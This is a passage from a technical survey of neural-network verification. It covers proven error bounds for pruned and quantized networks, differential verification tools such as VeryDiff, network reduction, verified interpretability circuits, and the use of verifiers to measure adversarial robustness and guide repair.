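For a sum between −1 and 3, the line is 0.75x + 0.375 and the largest error is 0.375. Replacing the same ReLU with 0 would cause an error of up to 3, and replacing it with x would cause an error of up to 1. No line has a smaller maximum error than 0.375. The line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3) passes through 0.75 at x = 0, so any line within e of both endpoints is at least 0.75 − e there. The ReLU is 0 at that point, so e must be at least 0.75 − e, which means e is at least 0.375.

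The error shrinks as l or u approaches 0. For a sum between −0.01 and 3, it is only about 0.005. Lahav and Katz call a neuron relaxed-redundant if e stays below a threshold that the user picks. Checking this takes only the two bounds on the weighted sum and no further query. On all 45 ACAS Xu networks, over the whole input domain, the cumulative results were:

| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Proven bound on output error |
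|---|---|---|
| Stably inactive | 4.0% | 0 |
| Also stably active | 4.2% | 0 |
| Also unstable, e up to 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| Also unstable, e up to 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| Also unstable, e up to 0.01 | 4.9% | 525.1 |

Going from 4.2% to 4.9% removes about two more neurons per network but raises the proven error bound from 0 to 525. Removing those two neurons may not save anything, because absorbing a neuron with a sloped line, like folding a layer, can add more connections than it removes.

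The bound grows so fast because later weights magnify each error. At the neuron itself, the neuron's own e is simply added to the error from earlier removals. The next weighted sum then multiplies each incoming error by the absolute value of its weight and adds the results, and this repeats in each layer. If the absolute incoming weights of every neuron total 5, an error of 0.01 in every neuron of the first of six hidden layers can become 0.01 × 5⁶, or about 156, at the output.

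That calculation assumes all the errors peak on the same input and reinforce one another. In a real network, many would cancel out or reach inactive neurons. Lahav and Katz call their bounds "far from tight", and the true change in the output may be tiny. But the proof doesn't rule out a change of 525, so it is useless to an engineer who needs a limit.

### Pruning first and proving afterwards

An engineer can also work in the reverse order by pruning the network with an ordinary heuristic, retraining it, and then using a verifier to check how close it is to the original. This can shrink a network much further because the pruning doesn't need a proof first, but the later proof may fail. Retraining can change any remaining weight, so the verifier has to compare the two networks as wholes.

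Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the results greatly overestimates how much the networks can differ. For example, if x is between 0 and 10, the one-neuron networks ReLU(x) and ReLU(0.98x) have outputs in [0, 10] and [0, 9.8]. Subtracting these intervals gives a difference anywhere from −9.8 to 10, but the true difference is 0.02x, which never exceeds 0.2.

Differential verification, which Brandon Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020, tracks the difference itself from layer to layer. Let x and y be the values that enter a layer in the two networks, and let Δ = x − y. The difference between the weighted sums is

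(W₁x + b₁) − (W₂y + b₂) = W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂)

Both networks receive the same input, so Δ starts at 0. If their weights are similar, the other two terms are small too. A ReLU never enlarges the difference, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) lies between 0 and x − y. In the example, the method gives the exact range, 0 to 0.2.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeryDiff, a tool built on this principle. It represents every value as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a weighted sum of unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. The two networks and their difference share the unknowns that represent the input, which preserves the correlation between them. When a ReLU is unstable, VeryDiff approximates it and adds a new unknown for the error. If the final bounds are too loose, it splits the input region in half and repeats the analysis on each half.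 The method needs networks of equal depth, but rows of zeros can replace pruned neurons.

To measure what the tracked difference contributes, Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without it. The tests on handwritten digits used small neighbourhoods of individual images, and those on particle and rice data used larger regions:

| Property | Networks | Hidden neurons | Queries | Proofs with tracking | Proofs without |
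|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance 0.05 | ACAS Xu, pruned | 300 | 306 | 150 | 149 |
| Tolerance 1.0 | MNIST, pruned | 200 | 701 | 352 | 23 |
| Tolerance 1.0 | MNIST, pruned and retrained | 200–3,072 | 3,200 | 484 | 106 |
| Same label | MNIST, pruned | 200–1,024 | 1,199 | 885 | 895 |
| Same label | MNIST, pruned and retrained | 200–3,072 | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| Same label if confident | Particle jets, pruned and retrained | 40–160 | 1,600 | 77 | 73 |
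| Same label if confident | Rice grains, pruned | 40–160 | 640 | 236 | 200 |
| Same label if confident | Rice grains, pruned and retrained | 40–160 | 1,152 | 347 | 339 |

Tracking the difference between the two networks helps most when proving tolerances on MNIST, where inputs have 784 values and repeatedly halving the input region soon becomes impractical. Halving alone works well enough on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs.

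Heuristic pruning often broke the tolerance on ACAS Xu. The pruned networks had lost 5% to 30% of their neurons, and VeryDiff found a counterexample for 153 of the 306 queries. The real failure rate was higher, because Teuber and colleagues had already discarded the queries on which the centre of the region violated the tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved 121 of the same queries, compared with VeryDiff's 150, and was 15 times slower in the median. However, every tool ran on a single processor thread, which disadvantaged α,β-CROWN because it normally uses a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples on MNIST, 110 compared with VeryDiff's 62.

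Test accuracy is a poor indicator of such failures. Removing 51% of one MNIST network's weights and then retraining it reduced its accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points. Yet across the four retrained MNIST networks, VeryDiff found 310 counterexamples to the tolerance, and about three quarters of the queries remained unresolved after two minutes each.

### Why confidence makes labels easier to compare

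For same-label equivalence, tracking the difference slightly reduced the number of proofs. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to differential verification in general. The original network may choose a label by a lead of almost 0. If the bounds allow pruning to reduce that lead by even 0.01, they also allow the label to change. A tight bound on the difference then proves no more than a loose one, and computing it takes time that the verifier could spend on further splits.

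Their remedy is to exempt inputs on which the original network is unsure. Lahav and Katz had already suggested ignoring borderline inputs. Teuber and colleagues turn this into a property with a threshold δ of at least 0.5: the two networks must choose the same label on every input for which the original's confidence is at least δ. Confidence here is the softmax value, which converts scores z into shares that sum to 1. If label i has a confidence of at least δ, then

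e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ) ≥ δ implies zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)) for every other label j

Multiplying out and moving all the terms with e^(zᵢ) to one side gives (1 − δ)e^(zᵢ) ≥ δ·Σ e^(zⱼ), where the sum now covers only the other labels. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so taking logarithms gives zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)) for every other label j. For δ = 0.9 the winning score leads by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. The pruned network therefore keeps the label if no score changes by more than 1.09, which a bound on the difference between the two networks' scores can prove. At δ = 0.5 the guaranteed lead is ln 1 = 0, which leaves no room for the scores to change.

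The particle-jet networks classify collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider and must be very small to run in real time. Teuber and colleagues took one with two layers of 20 neurons, pruned 10% of its neurons and retrained the rest. VeryDiff proved the property for δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without tracking the difference, it had covered only 19% of the input region after 10 minutes. Across all 1,600 queries, VeryDiff found 77 proofs, against 18 for α,β-CROWN, but also 1,427 counterexamples. Many of the counterexamples concern networks too inaccurate to deploy. For example, the same small network fell from 74.8% accuracy to 46.3% after losing 30% of its neurons, despite retraining. Some of the proofs are also weak, because they hold only for a confidence of at least 99.99999%.

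The confidence-based guarantee suits a system with a fallback for doubtful cases, such as a second model or a human reviewer. It depends on the original network being right when it is confident, because a pruned network that copies a confident mistake still satisfies the property. The method also works less well as the networks drift apart. On the rice data, the median speedup from tracking the difference was more than 100-fold while the weights were still close, then fell as pruning and retraining moved them further apart. The speedup was also smaller with four hidden layers than with two.

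*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to compare two slightly different inputs to a single network. The adapted method verified robustness across a whole input domain, again exempting low-confidence predictions, on networks up to 500 neurons wide or six layers deep. The earlier method it was compared against handled about 15 neurons.

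### Bounding the error from quantization

Quantization seems well suited to differential verification because it changes each weight only slightly. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the original network's proof to verify a compressed version. It likewise reports that these parts carry over better to quantized networks than to pruned ones, though it acknowledges that the method's overall speed may be unsatisfactory.

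A fully quantized network rounds its weights, but it also rounds the output of every neuron and caps it at a fixed maximum. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) works through a toy network by hand. Rounding only the weights changes that network's output by up to 0.044, and rounding the neurons' outputs as well raises this to 0.067.

Zhang and colleagues' tool first bounds the difference layer by layer, adding the possible rounding error at each neuron. If these bounds don't prove the requested limit, the tool encodes both networks together as a mixed-integer program, which makes the method complete. They tested it on an ACAS Xu network and on four fully connected MNIST networks with 100 to 1,024 hidden neurons, using 4 to 10 bits per number. The layer-by-layer bounds alone settled 60% of the tasks. Adding the mixed-integer program raised this to 86% within an hour per task, and including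 the difference bounds as constraints in the program raised it to 89%.

The difference bounds proved far fewer error limits with fewer bits and more layers. On an MNIST network with two layers of 512 neurons, they proved 128 of 150 limits at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. With four layers of 1,024 neurons, they proved 27 at 8 bits and 1 at 4 bits. Quantizing the larger network to 4 bits barely reduced its accuracy on test images, from 97.97% to 97.71%.

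An engineer can use such a limit to choose the number of bits for a network whose numerical output matters. For a classifier, the limit does not guarantee that the label stays the same, because Zhang and colleagues bound only the score of the class that the original network predicts. If that score is 5.0 and proven to move by at most 0.2, another class's score could still rise from 4.9 to 6.0 and change the label. A guarantee would also require bounds on the other classes' scores.

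### Guarantees for most inputs

Each of these proofs fails if the networks differ too much on even one input. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead proves that the networks' outputs stay within a tolerance of each other on at least a given share of a region, such as 99.99%. Like VeryDiff, it tracks the difference between the networks, which it encloses between two linear functions of the input. It then treats the input values as independent and uniformly distributed, and calculates, without sampling, how often those linear functions can go outside the tolerance.

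For the calculation Li and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality. If a random quantity Z has variance σ² and never strays more than M from its mean, then

P(Z exceeds its mean by at least t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

Earlier methods of this kind typically rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the values. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which is often small when two networks are nearly the same. In an example from Li and colleagues, a single input x is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference between the networks' outputs lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within the tolerance for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6%. Calculating directly from the same two lines guarantees 78%, because the lower line falls below −0.5 only when x is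 less than about −0.56 and the upper line never reaches 0.5. General inequalities are useful when there are hundreds of inputs, because direct calculation becomes harder.

Li and colleagues compared SimCert with NeuroDiff, an older differential verifier, on a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, after pruning between 1% and 15% of it. They varied 30 randomly chosen pixels and measured the largest radius each method could certify. At 10% pruning and a tolerance of 0.1, NeuroDiff's worst-case proof reached a radius of 0.299, and SimCert's proof for 99.99% of inputs reached 0.350. Across all four pruning rates, SimCert's radius was between 9% and 20% larger. NeuroDiff proved fewer properties than VeryDiff in Teuber and colleagues' tests, so a stronger worst-case verifier might close some of that gap.

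Whether 99.99% is good enough depends on where the inputs come from. If they were uniform over the region, a camera system that processes 1,000 images per second could exceed the tolerance about once every ten seconds. Real images are not uniform, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so failures could be much rarer or much more common. The guarantee fits random sensor noise best. It does not protect against an attacker, who would search for inputs in the remaining 0.01%.

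## Smaller networks that match the original on part of its inputs

Another way to remove more neurons is to shrink the input domain and keep the guarantee for every input that remains. A neuron that is stable on a domain is also stable on every part of it, and more neurons usually become stable as the domain shrinks. Take a neuron in the first hidden layer with weights wᵢ, and let s be its weighted sum at the centre of a region in which each input can move by up to ε. Within the region, the sum ranges from

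s − ε·Σ|wᵢ| to s + ε·Σ|wᵢ|

so the neuron is stable if |s| ≥ ε·Σ|wᵢ|. If s is 0.3 and the absolute weights total 10, the neuron is unstable at a radius of 0.05 but stable at 0.03. Narrower ranges in one layer also produce narrower ranges in the next. Around any input where no neuron's sum is exactly 0, there is therefore a region so small that every neuron is stable. All the layers fold together there, and the network becomes a single linear map.

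The price is that the smaller network is valid only on that region. Outside it, the two networks can give completely different outputs.

### One small network per box

Lahav and Katz cover the whole domain with a method they call slicing, which divides the domain into boxes and simplifies a separate copy of the network for each box. At run time, a program looks up the box that contains the input and evaluates only that box's network. For the ACAS Xu networks, they halved the range of each of the 5 inputs three times, which gives 8 intervals per input and 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes.

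A mixed-integer solver, limited to 10 seconds per query, proved that an average of 67.3% of the neurons were stable in each box, compared with 4.2% on the whole domain. Lahav and Katz then ran their full procedure on 50 randomly chosen boxes. They used 100,000 random inputs per box to rule out candidates and gave the verifier Marabou up to four hours per query. On average they removed 82.5% of the neurons: 70.2% were stable, and 12.3% were unstable but could be removed without changing the label. Another 7.2% stayed undecided because Marabou timed out. The long queries added few stable neurons, since the mixed-integer solver had already proved 68.5% of the neurons stable.

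In some boxes, every neuron could be removed, which left a linear map, but in another only 58% could. Removing the full 82.5% is guaranteed to preserve the network's labels but not its scores, so anyone who needs identical scores can remove only the stable neurons.

The main drawback is storage. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs, so it has 5·50 + 5·50² + 50·5 = 13,000 weights and 305 constants. Removing 82.5% of the hidden neurons leaves about 52, or 8.75 per layer if they are spread evenly. Such a network has about 470 weights and 58 constants, and takes roughly 25 times less arithmetic to evaluate. But 32,768 such networks contain about 17 million numbers, 1,300 times as many as the original. At four bytes per number, slicing all 45 ACAS Xu networks would increase their total size from 2.4 megabytes to about 3 gigabytes.

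The true total would probably be higher, because absorbing a stably active neuron can create connections that skip layers. If every remaining neuron were connected to every neuron in every later layer, the 45 families would need about 10 gigabytes. Even if the network were linear on every box, so that each box needed only 25 weights and 5 constants, each family would still be 74 times larger than its original network. Lahav and Katz recommend slicing where storage is plentiful and speed is crucial. ACAS Xu may be a poor fit, since its developers wanted small networks.

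Slicing does not work for images. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, boxes. Halving the ranges of 15 pixels would produce only 32,768 boxes, but the other 769 pixels would keep their full range, so few additional neurons would become stable. Lahav and Katz suggest slicing the values of a small intermediate layer instead, but they did not test this.

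### Reducing a network before verifying it

A smaller network that matches the original only on one region of inputs is sufficient if it is used only there. For example, a local robustness query concerns only slight variations of one image, so a verifier can shrink the network for that query and discard the smaller version afterwards.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) does this with a tool called REDNet. REDNet computes linear bounds to find the neurons that are stable on the queried region, and deletes the inactive ones. The stably active neurons in a layer together add a linear function of the layer's input to each sum in the next layer, as in folding. REDNet replaces them with a smaller group that has one neuron for each of these functions. It raises each new neuron's constant until the neuron's sum can't be negative anywhere in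 the region, so the ReLU has no effect, and subtracts the same amount in the next layer. The reduced network is equivalent to the original on the region, apart from rounding errors.

Zhong and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and three stably active neurons, which together add x₁ − x₂ + 1 to one output and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 to the other. REDNet replaces the three neurons with two, one for each expression. Because x₁ − x₂ + 1 can fall to −1, REDNet computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2) and subtracts 1 afterwards. The other expression is never below 3, so it needs no adjustment. REDNet works backwards from the last hidden layer, so that the layer after the one it is reducing is already small.

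Unlike LEO's merge, REDNet's construction doesn't require linearly dependent weights. In Serra and colleagues' most strongly regularized MNIST classifiers of width 100, about 58 neurons in the second hidden layer were stably active, and LEO could merge none of them. That layer feeds ten outputs, so REDNet's construction could replace the 58 neurons with 10.

Zhong and colleagues tested REDNet on 12 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with about 30 robustness properties each. They left out properties with known counterexamples. Five of the networks show the range of results:

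| Network | Trained for robustness | ReLU neurons | After reduction | α,β-CROWN, original | α,β-CROWN, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | no | 1,536 | 992 | 100.5 s | 89.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | no | 14,436 | 7,607 | 39.3 s | 30.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | yes | 48,064 | 3,251 | 43.3 s | 26.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | yes | 62,464 | 6,495 | 26.9 s | 20.0 s |
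| CIFAR-100, residual | yes | 286,820 | 7,207 | 14.3 s | 5.7 s |

Across all 12 networks, the number of neurons fell by an average factor of 10.6, and by a factor of 95 in the best case. The five networks trained for robustness shrank by a factor of 19.5 on average, and the other seven by a factor of 4.2. Robust training may explain this difference by making more neurons stable, but those five networks were also the largest, and the perturbation radii varied.

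Verification sped up much less than the networks shrank. α,β-CROWN became 1.5 times faster on average and proved 346 properties instead of 335, with a limit of 300 seconds for each. This is probably because REDNet removes only stable neurons, which never needed to be split. REDNet also rewrites convolutional layers as fully connected ones, which can take longer to compute.

REDNet turns every network, even a residual one, into a plain chain of layers, which more tools support. Two older verifiers, VeriNet and PRIMA, became 1.65 and 2 times faster, respectively. VeriNet proved 102 properties instead of 81, but 18 of the 21 additional proofs were for two networks whose original format it didn't support.

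In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) accept some error to remove unstable neurons as well. Their method also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose output approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. It first bounds each neuron's output on the queried region. It then deletes each group of neurons whose bounds all lie within a distance δ of a common value, and replaces the group's contribution to the next layer with an interval that contains every value the contribution could have.

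An example in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this to three neurons. Two always output 0, the third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11, and their weights to the next neuron are 1, 1 and −5. Their total contribution is

1·0 + 1·0 − 5·[0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45]

The reduced network omits all three neurons and adds an unknown number between −0.55 and −0.45 instead.

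The reduced network's possible outputs therefore include all of the original's, and usually some others. If none of these outputs violates the property, the original satisfies it too. But a violation in the reduced network doesn't prove that the original violates the property. Suppose the output must stay above 0 and the rest of the network always contributes at least 0.6. The output is then at least 0.05, which proves the property. If the rest can contribute as little as 0.5, the reduced network allows an output of −0.05, which the original might never produce. In that case the method keeps more neurons and tries again, until it proves the property or returns to the original network.

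On fully connected MNIST networks with two to six layers of 256 neurons, Ladner and Althoff kept 5% to 15% of the neurons at a radius of 0.01 and could still verify every image they tested. Merging neurons into larger groups shrinks the network further, but some images can then no longer be verified. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons, at a radius of 0.005, a δ of 0.1 left 24% of the neurons, and 69% of the images that were provable on the original network remained provable. A δ of 0.005 left 42% of the neurons, and all of those images remained provable. On the ReLU network of the same size, about 55% of the neurons remained whatever the value of δ. Most of the merged neurons in that network were always inactive, so exact deletion would also have removed them.

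Merging helps more with images, because neighbouring pixels often have similar values. On a convolutional sigmoid network for MNIST, merging similar pixels reduced the 784 inputs to 28 on average and cut the verification time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. For one ACAS Xu property, merging left 61% of the neurons and cut the time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. The verifier repeatedly splits the input region for that property, but it had to reduce the network only once, because a reduction that is valid on a region is valid on all its parts. Ladner and Althoff measured these times with their own verifier, which encloses each layer's values in zonotopes. A tool like α,β-CROWN might gain less.

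### Subnetworks with a proof

Researchers also look for small subnetworks to understand a network. In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into understandable parts, a circuit is a set of components, such as neurons or convolutional filters, responsible for a particular behaviour. The usual methods test a candidate circuit on sample inputs, so it may stop matching the full network when an input changes slightly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to rule out such mismatches.

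Let G be the full network and C a circuit within it. To run the circuit alone, they hold every component outside C at a fixed value, normally 0. The circuit is input-robust on a region Z, with a tolerance δ, if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where Z consists of small neighbourhoods around a few sample inputs. With the outside components at 0, such a circuit is simply a pruned network that is equivalent to the original within a tolerance on Z.

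Hadad and colleagues check the condition by joining the full network and the circuit into one paired network with a shared input. An ordinary verifier can then determine whether the scores of the full network and the circuit ever differ by more than δ.

A greedy algorithm uses this check to find a circuit. It starts with the whole network and queries the verifier once for each component, working from the last layer to the first. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the condition. Each query covers all the removals so far, which avoids the problem of neurons that can be removed individually but not together.

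#### Four kinds of minimality

The result isn't necessarily the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The network combines all six components with XOR. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs x₂ for every input. The paper distinguishes four kinds of minimality, from weakest to strongest:

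| Kind | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component is indispensable | v₁ to v₆ |
| Locally minimal | no single component can go | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | no group of components can go | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is locally minimal because removing any one component changes the output. But v₂ and v₃ cancel, so removing both leaves it unchanged. The circuit v₂, v₄ computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and no smaller part of it is faithful, although v₁ alone is a smaller faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues mistakenly give v₁ to v₅ as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. Removing any one of those five components changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The full set of six is a correct example, since removing v₆ doesn't change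 the output.

If the greedy algorithm starts with v₆, it removes v₆ and then stops, because none of the other five components can be removed on its own. It returns a circuit five times as large as necessary.

Stronger guarantees generally take more queries. For a network with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log₂ n queries. A single pass of the greedy algorithm takes n queries. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but can take up to n(n + 1)/2 queries. With 72 components, the binary search takes about 7 queries, the single pass takes 72, and the repeated passes take up to 2,628.

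A single greedy pass guarantees subset-minimality if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit that lacked some component c. When the algorithm tested c, all the smaller circuit's components were still present, so the circuit without c would have been faithful and the algorithm would have dropped c. The toy network is not monotonic, because v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not.

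Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds under two conditions. First, the circuit must stay faithful when the components outside it take any values they could have on a region at least as large as Z. Second, for any two inputs in that region, some single input must give part of the network its values from one and the rest its values from the other. Even two neurons that both compute ReLU(x) violate the second condition, because no input makes one of them 0 and the other 1. Trained networks probably violate it too, so the guarantee of subset-minimality may rarely apply in practice.

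Finding a cardinally minimal circuit is harder still. If monotonicity holds, every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each group whose removal breaks the full network, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of components, so Hadad and colleagues checked only groups of up to three. This took thousands of queries per input on a small MNIST network and gave a lower bound on the circuit's size. Some of the greedy circuits matched this bound, so they are the smallest possible if monotonicity holds.

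#### How the proven circuits compare

In their main experiments, Hadad and colleagues compared the greedy algorithm with and without a verifier on four networks. The version without a verifier checked only the sample inputs themselves. They built about 100 circuits per network with each method, using three sample inputs for each circuit, all from the same class if the network was a classifier. They then used α,β-CROWN to check what share of the circuits found without the verifier were robust on the neighbourhoods around the samples. The circuits found with the verifier were all robust by construction.

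| Network | Components | Radius | Sampled circuits: size | Sampled circuits: robust | Proven circuits: size | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
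| Runway images, convolutional | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The MNIST network has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons. This makes 34 including the outputs, although the paper gives a total of 31. The runway network outputs a single number for steering an aircraft on the ground.

Most of the sampled circuits failed within a small distance of the inputs used to find them, and making a circuit provably robust required only one to three more components on average. But the sampled circuits took less than a second to find, and checking them on three unaltered inputs is a weak test. A search that also tried adversarial examples at each step would probably find more robust circuits without a verifier, though it couldn't prove that they were robust.

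The proven circuits may also be larger than necessary, because the algorithm has to keep a component when its query times out. This probably happened often on CIFAR-10, where 72 queries took 50 minutes, an average of 41 seconds each, close to the limit of 45 seconds.

For the classifiers, the proof covers only the score of the correct class, which may change by up to 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by up to 5 on traffic signs. Like Zhang and colleagues' limits for quantized networks, this doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the correct class to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up. The proven circuits then averaged 12.0 neurons and the sampled ones 5.2, and 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. This requirement doesn't cover the other eight classes, so it doesn't guarantee the label either.

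Holding the outside components at 0 can give them values they never have in normal use. Hadad and colleagues also tested circuits by letting these components take any values that inputs in a neighbourhood could produce, while the circuit ran on the unaltered input. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting the outside components to 0 or to their averages passed this test, depending on the network and the method. On MNIST, the proven circuits had 17 neurons, compared with 20 for those found by setting the outside components to 0. On CIFAR-10, with a much stricter tolerance of 0.1, the proven circuits contained 66 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each to find. About 31% of the robustness checks on CIFAR-10 timed out, and the percentages exclude them.

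As with slicing, the number of neurons that can be removed depends largely on the size of the region. On MNIST, the proven input-robust circuits averaged 14.5 neurons at a radius of 0.005, 15.8 at 0.01, and 28.8 of the 34 at 0.05, where none of the sampled circuits were robust. A circuit of 15 neurons therefore describes how the network handles three particular digits and their close variations, and another three digits may need a different circuit.

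## Using a verifier's counterexamples to test defences and repair networks

When a robustness query fails, the counterexample is an adversarial example. An engineer can repeat the query at different radii to find the smallest change to an input that changes the network's answer. This measures a defence without relying on any particular attack. Counterexamples also show where a network needs correcting, so a repair tool can change the weights until the verifier finds no more.

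### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

For an input x and a wrong label t, the minimal adversarial distance is

d(x, t) = min ‖x′ − x‖∞ over all x′ with argmax f(x′) = t

An attack gives only an upper limit on the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, because a closer one may exist. A verifier can also supply a lower limit by proving that there is none within some radius. A binary search narrows the gap between the limits, starting from 0 and the distance of the example the attack found. Each step queries the verifier at the midpoint. If the verifier proves that no adversarial example is that close, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit. Otherwise, the distance of the verifier's counterexample becomes the new upper limit. Narrowing a gap of 0.2 to less than 0.001 takes at most eight queries.

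Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used this search to test both an attack and a defence. Their network was a fully connected MNIST classifier with three layers of 24 neurons and an accuracy of 97%. They also trained a second network of the same shape with adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network with PGD and trains it on the resulting examples. They picked 10 test images and tried to reach each of the 9 wrong labels, which made 90 cases per network. The search started from the results of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradient descent to look for the closest input with the target label. The verifier was Reluplex, and many of its searches timed out:

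| Network | Cases solved | Attack's mean distance, solved cases | Proven minimum, solved cases | Attack's mean distance, all 90 | Best known distance, all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| Adversarial training | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.203 |

In the solved cases, the nearest adversarial example was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack had found. Many individual gaps reached 30% or 40%, because gradient descent can settle in a local minimum. The average gap was the same for both networks, which is good evidence for adversarial training. Some defences appear to work only because they make nearby adversarial examples harder for an attack to find. If adversarial training had done that, the average gap would have been much larger on the adversarially trained network.

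Reluplex solved 35 cases for both the original network and the adversarially trained one. In these cases, adversarial training raised the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. But in 7 of the 35, the nearest adversarial example moved closer, by 12.8% on average.

The factor of 4.2 is probably too high for the full set of 90 cases, because the ordinary network's solved cases were those where it was easiest to fool. The attack's mean distance was 0.042 in those 38 cases, so it must have been about 0.078 in the other 52. With the best known distances for all 90 cases, the factor falls to 3.3. These distances are only upper limits where the search timed out, but they are enough to calculate a minimum improvement. Even if the nine unsolved distances for the adversarially trained network were 0, its mean would be 0.9 × 0.193, or about 0.174. The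 ordinary network's mean is at most 0.061. Adversarial training therefore raised the mean distance at least 2.8 times in these cases, which cover only ten images.

Carlini and colleagues could not explain why the adversarially trained network was easier to verify. They counted the neurons that change state between an image and its nearest adversarial example and found no significant difference between the networks. But those examples were about four times as far away on the adversarially trained network, so its neurons seem to switch less often per unit of distance. That may be why the larger radii did not make the queries harder, though it doesn't explain why the queries became easier.

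Later measurements cover far more images but usually test only one radius. In Kaulen's run for the 2026 competition, only about 5% of the queries timed out, whereas Reluplex failed to finish 58% of its searches on the ordinary network. Training had made Kaulen's networks easier to verify, so faster verifiers account for only part of the improvement. Testing at a single radius gives a certified accuracy but doesn't show how far beyond that radius each image is safe.

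### What a small network says about a large one

Adversarial training works on networks of any size, but in 2017 a complete verifier could handle only a few hundred neurons. Carlini and colleagues argued that small experiments are still informative, because a defence that is ineffective on large problems is likely to be ineffective on small ones too. An engineer can therefore apply the defence to a small network and use a verifier to check whether it works. If it does, there is more reason to trust it on large networks.

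The same defence can be used to train networks of both sizes, but its effect may depend on the size. Carlini and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training works for networks with sufficient capacity. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) tested another defence, data augmentation, which adds slightly altered copies of the training images. It made classifiers with 100 hidden neurons less robust to attacks than ordinary training did, but it made an 18-layer convolutional network more robust.

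This reversal shows that a defence can fail on a small network and work on a large one. The argument holds only if defences that work on a small network rarely fail on a large one. Carlini and colleagues offer no direct evidence for this, and the reversal is a reason for caution about assuming it.

Whether a verifier reveals a failure depends on how many queries it finishes. Here it finished enough to prove an average improvement, but some images may still have become easier to attack.

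Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion depends on how often ineffective defences pass the small test. Suppose that 20% of proposed defences work on large networks, and that all of these pass, along with 30% of the others. Of every 100 defences, 44 would then pass but only 20 would work, so a defence that passed would probably be ineffective. The test would still be a useful filter, because it would eliminate 56 ineffective defences.

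### Verifying and retraining in a loop

A repair tool needs to correct a network without spoiling its other behaviour. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, express this as an optimization problem:

minimize J(θ) subject to s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in D

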